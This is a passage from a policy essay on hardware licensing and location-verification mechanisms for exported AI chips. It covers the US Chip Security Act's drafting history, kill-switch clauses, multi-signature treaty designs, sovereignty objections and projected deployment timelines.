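A government could combine licensing with location checks by licensing only chips that had just proved they were in the right country. But a copied key would defeat this without anyone touching the lock, because the authorizer would sign licenses for the smuggled chips. Petrie's main block also has no secret to answer a location check with, so the chip would need a separate identity key. A data center cut off from the internet can receive licenses by hand but can't answer a timed message, so it would need inspectors instead.

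### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, proposes something much closer to a location check than to a lock on the chip. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to a press release from Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*.

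Supporters then tried to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) confirmed that the act was in the House's final version, though it was not yet law.

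The fullest recent wording is in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the defense bill in June. Negotiators may have changed details since. It would require AI chips exported to any foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. The term covers

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
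- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organization the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- location checks with a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Commerce Department decides can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The first two options don't involve the chip. The Commerce Department chooses among the options and may set different requirements for different regions and buyers. A trusted cloud company might only have to count its chips, while an unknown company in a smuggling hub might have to install location software.

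In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical, and the dummy servers alleged in the March 2026 indictment support it. An auditor who checked each chip's identity electronically would be harder to fool than one who read labels.

The amendment also covers only exported chips, not those inside the United States. Someone who bought chips through an American front company and smuggled them abroad might therefore get chips without the mechanism.

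If the defense bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines, the schedule would be as follows.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports which mechanisms it plans to require | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
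| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | up to 2 years after that assessment | as late as December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines. Rehman points out that the original bill set shorter deadlines, with 180 days for the first mechanisms instead of a year, and one year for the assessment of stronger mechanisms. It also said that the department "shall" require any stronger mechanisms it judged appropriate, while the later text says "may".

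The wording became weaker again between March and June. In the passages Rehman quotes, the committee's version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that made companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm. The June amendment requires mechanisms only as far as they are consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations, and the final rule "may" include the reporting duty. The amendment also lets the department waive any requirement if, among other conditions, it places an undue burden on US competitiveness and existing powers can't deal with competition from foreign chips.

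### Whether the Act allows a kill switch

No version of the Act requires chips to disable themselves, but the first directed the Commerce Department to study additional mechanisms, including ones that check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or act as a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticized this provision in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, the government could have made such mechanisms mandatory within two years after the study.

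Later versions soften this. The June amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) It also does not direct the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

This clause is weaker than the ban its supporters describe. CAIS Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says the clause ensures that required mechanisms don't affect what chips can do. As worded, the clause means only that the Act doesn't direct officials to require such features, which doesn't forbid them from doing so. Another part of the same clause preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers.

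On the other hand, the department would struggle to require a lock under the Act's first stage. The mechanism required at that stage has to help verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which a lock alone doesn't do, and has to use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The second stage is broader, because the department must examine methods that prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, a phrase that could describe licensing, and may then require those it finds appropriate. A chip company ordered to build a lock under this power would probably sue, and its best argument would be the clause on kill switches.

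The second stage would require the department to estimate the cost of defeating each method "at-scale", which would directly help anyone designing a lock. Nobody has published such an estimate for a modern AI accelerator. The department's first estimate would be due within two years of enactment, with annual updates for three more years.

### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

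Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

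Some public evidence supports Foster's position. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can use to monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers who use such a tool want to know where their own chips are and have no reason to falsify its data.

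Nvidia and the SIA may both be right, because "feasible" can mean either that a chip can report its location or that the report is reliable even when the owner tries to fake it. Foster's account suggests that Nvidia's chips could do the first, but it doesn't show that they could do the second. The SIA's complaint that the requirements are untested is fair on the second point, though it is a better argument for testing them than for dropping them.

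Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips. This appears to be the closest any member of Congress has come to proposing offline licensing. According to Newsroom America, a chip could connect only after its license has been verified. If "connect" means joining a network, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chip off outside networks, a gap that a deadman's switch would close.

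### Treaties with several signatures

CNAS also saw a use for licenses in international agreements. A country might agree to report its largest training runs and to let others verify the reports, and its chips would lose their licenses if it refused.

In an agreement among rivals, no government would want another to hold the only signing key. Some proposals therefore require several states to approve each license, using the kind of shared control that Ansari surveys. If *k* of *n* states have to sign, any *k* of them can license chips without the others, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

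If two states must both sign, either can shut down the other's AI industry, but doing so gives the other a reason to retaliate. If five of nine states must sign, any five could license their own chips and refuse the other four. Requiring seven signatures means a group must be larger to favor itself, but it also lets any three states block authorization for everyone. A high threshold suits a treaty meant to halt dangerous AI development, because a deadlock leaves the chips off, while a low threshold suits a treaty meant to guarantee access to computing.

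The lock has to be stronger under a treaty than in any export scheme, because its most likely attacker is a state. Tamper evidence helps only until that state leaves the treaty and starts unlocking its chips openly.

The lock might still give the other states time to respond. Using the earlier illustrative figures for ion-beam editing, with 1,000 edits per chip, a state with 1,000 machines would need about three years to produce 10,000 working chips. But the warning time includes only work that the state can't do in secret beforehand. It could spend years studying a few chips, leave the treaty once it had found a method, and begin unlocking the next day. If the method were quick to apply, the other states would get almost no warning. A treaty therefore needs a lock that takes a lot of work to defeat on every chip, such as one with thousands of separate blocks.

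A treaty also has to cover chips that a state makes itself. The other parties would have to monitor that state's chip factories, because a state that could secretly make unlocked accelerators would have little reason to break the locked ones.

### Someone else's off-switch

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. The Chip Security Act was then only a proposal, so even discussing such features can reduce customers' trust in a manufacturer.

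In July 2026, China also denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Friendly countries could raise the same objection as China. If they buy locked chips for their hospitals, banks and laboratories, they give a foreign authorizer the power to stop those chips from working. CSIS asks whether built-in controls will preserve trust in American technology or erode it. Buyers who lose that trust may choose chips made elsewhere, which would leave the United States with no control over their computing.

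These countries already depend on the United States, which can refuse to sell them chips and whose companies write the firmware, but licensing would add a different kind of dependence. A country under an export ban keeps the chips it has already bought, whereas under a licensing ban it would lose the use of those chips too, perhaps within days.

Long licenses and a slow fallback mode would both reduce the harm from a cutoff, but neither would remove the authorizer's power. With a 90-day license, a country in a dispute with the authorizer would have three months to negotiate, though smugglers would get the same extra time. A fallback mode running at, for example, 1% of normal speed would keep a few essential services running.

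Shared control is a better answer for countries that want a guarantee against being cut off. If an ally held one of the keys and any single key holder could license chips on the ally's territory, the ally wouldn't need the authorizer's approval. But the ally could then also license smuggled chips, so the arrangement suits countries that the United States trusts to enforce its export rules, and ordinary audits may be enough for those countries.

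Sovereignty is a strong argument against unilaterally putting the lock on every chip in the world. It is a much weaker argument against locking chips that the seller would otherwise refuse to export, because the buyer can decline the offer and be no worse off.

The defense bill would allow fewer sales of that kind. Another of its measures, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. But under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would also consider whether it could loosen export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which is close to the exchange CNAS proposed.

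### The chips that come first

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could take 18 months to four years to build the necessary hardware. If they started in January 2027, the first locked chips would go on sale between mid-2028 and the start of 2031.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones, which would put wide deployment between early 2031 and late 2034. By comparison, a location check in software could be on exported chips by the end of 2027.

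Whether the delay matters depends on how one counts the unlocked chips. Suppose that computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, every new chip has a lock from a certain date, and the older chips all keep running. After *y* years, the unlocked share of the world's capacity would be

2^(−12*y*/9)

This gives 40% after one year, 16% after two and 2.5% after four. By this measure the existing stock of chips soon becomes unimportant.

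The total amount of unlocked computing power looks worse, because it keeps growing until the first locked chip appears. It would reach four times its January 2027 level if development takes 18 months, and 40 times that level if development takes four years.

| Development time | First locked chips | Unlocked capacity, compared with January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | mid-2028 | 4 times |
| 2.5 years | mid-2029 | 10 times |
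| 4 years | early 2031 | 40 times |

The share is the better measure if the aim is to keep a rival from catching up, because a rival with old chips falls behind. The total matters more if the danger comes from any project above a fixed size, such as training a model that could help build a biological weapon. Old chips can do that work just as well after newer ones exist, and better training methods may reduce the number of chips needed.

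Some new chips will also lack a lock. CNAS noted that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips ran through a small number of allied countries, so only a few governments would have to agree. But China makes its own AI chips, and no American rule will put a lock in them. As an illustration, if 10% of new capacity came from manufacturers outside the scheme, the unlocked share of total capacity would still be about 12% after four years and would never fall below 10%.

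Another measure in the defense bill, the MATCH Act, is meant to address this gap by pushing US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Shepardson and Freifeld quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that negotiators softened the measure but it would still block several critical tools. If it works, it would reduce the number of unlocked chips in China more than a better lock could, because it would limit how many China can make.

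CNAS suggested installing the mechanisms early and leaving them unused until a government needed them. This would reduce the number of chips that can't be locked later. But if the owner has to switch the lock on, an owner who doesn't want it can leave it off. The alternative is to ship chips with the lock on and have the authorizer sign every request automatically. The lock would then be ready when a government needed it, but lawful owners would depend on the authorizer's servers from the first day.
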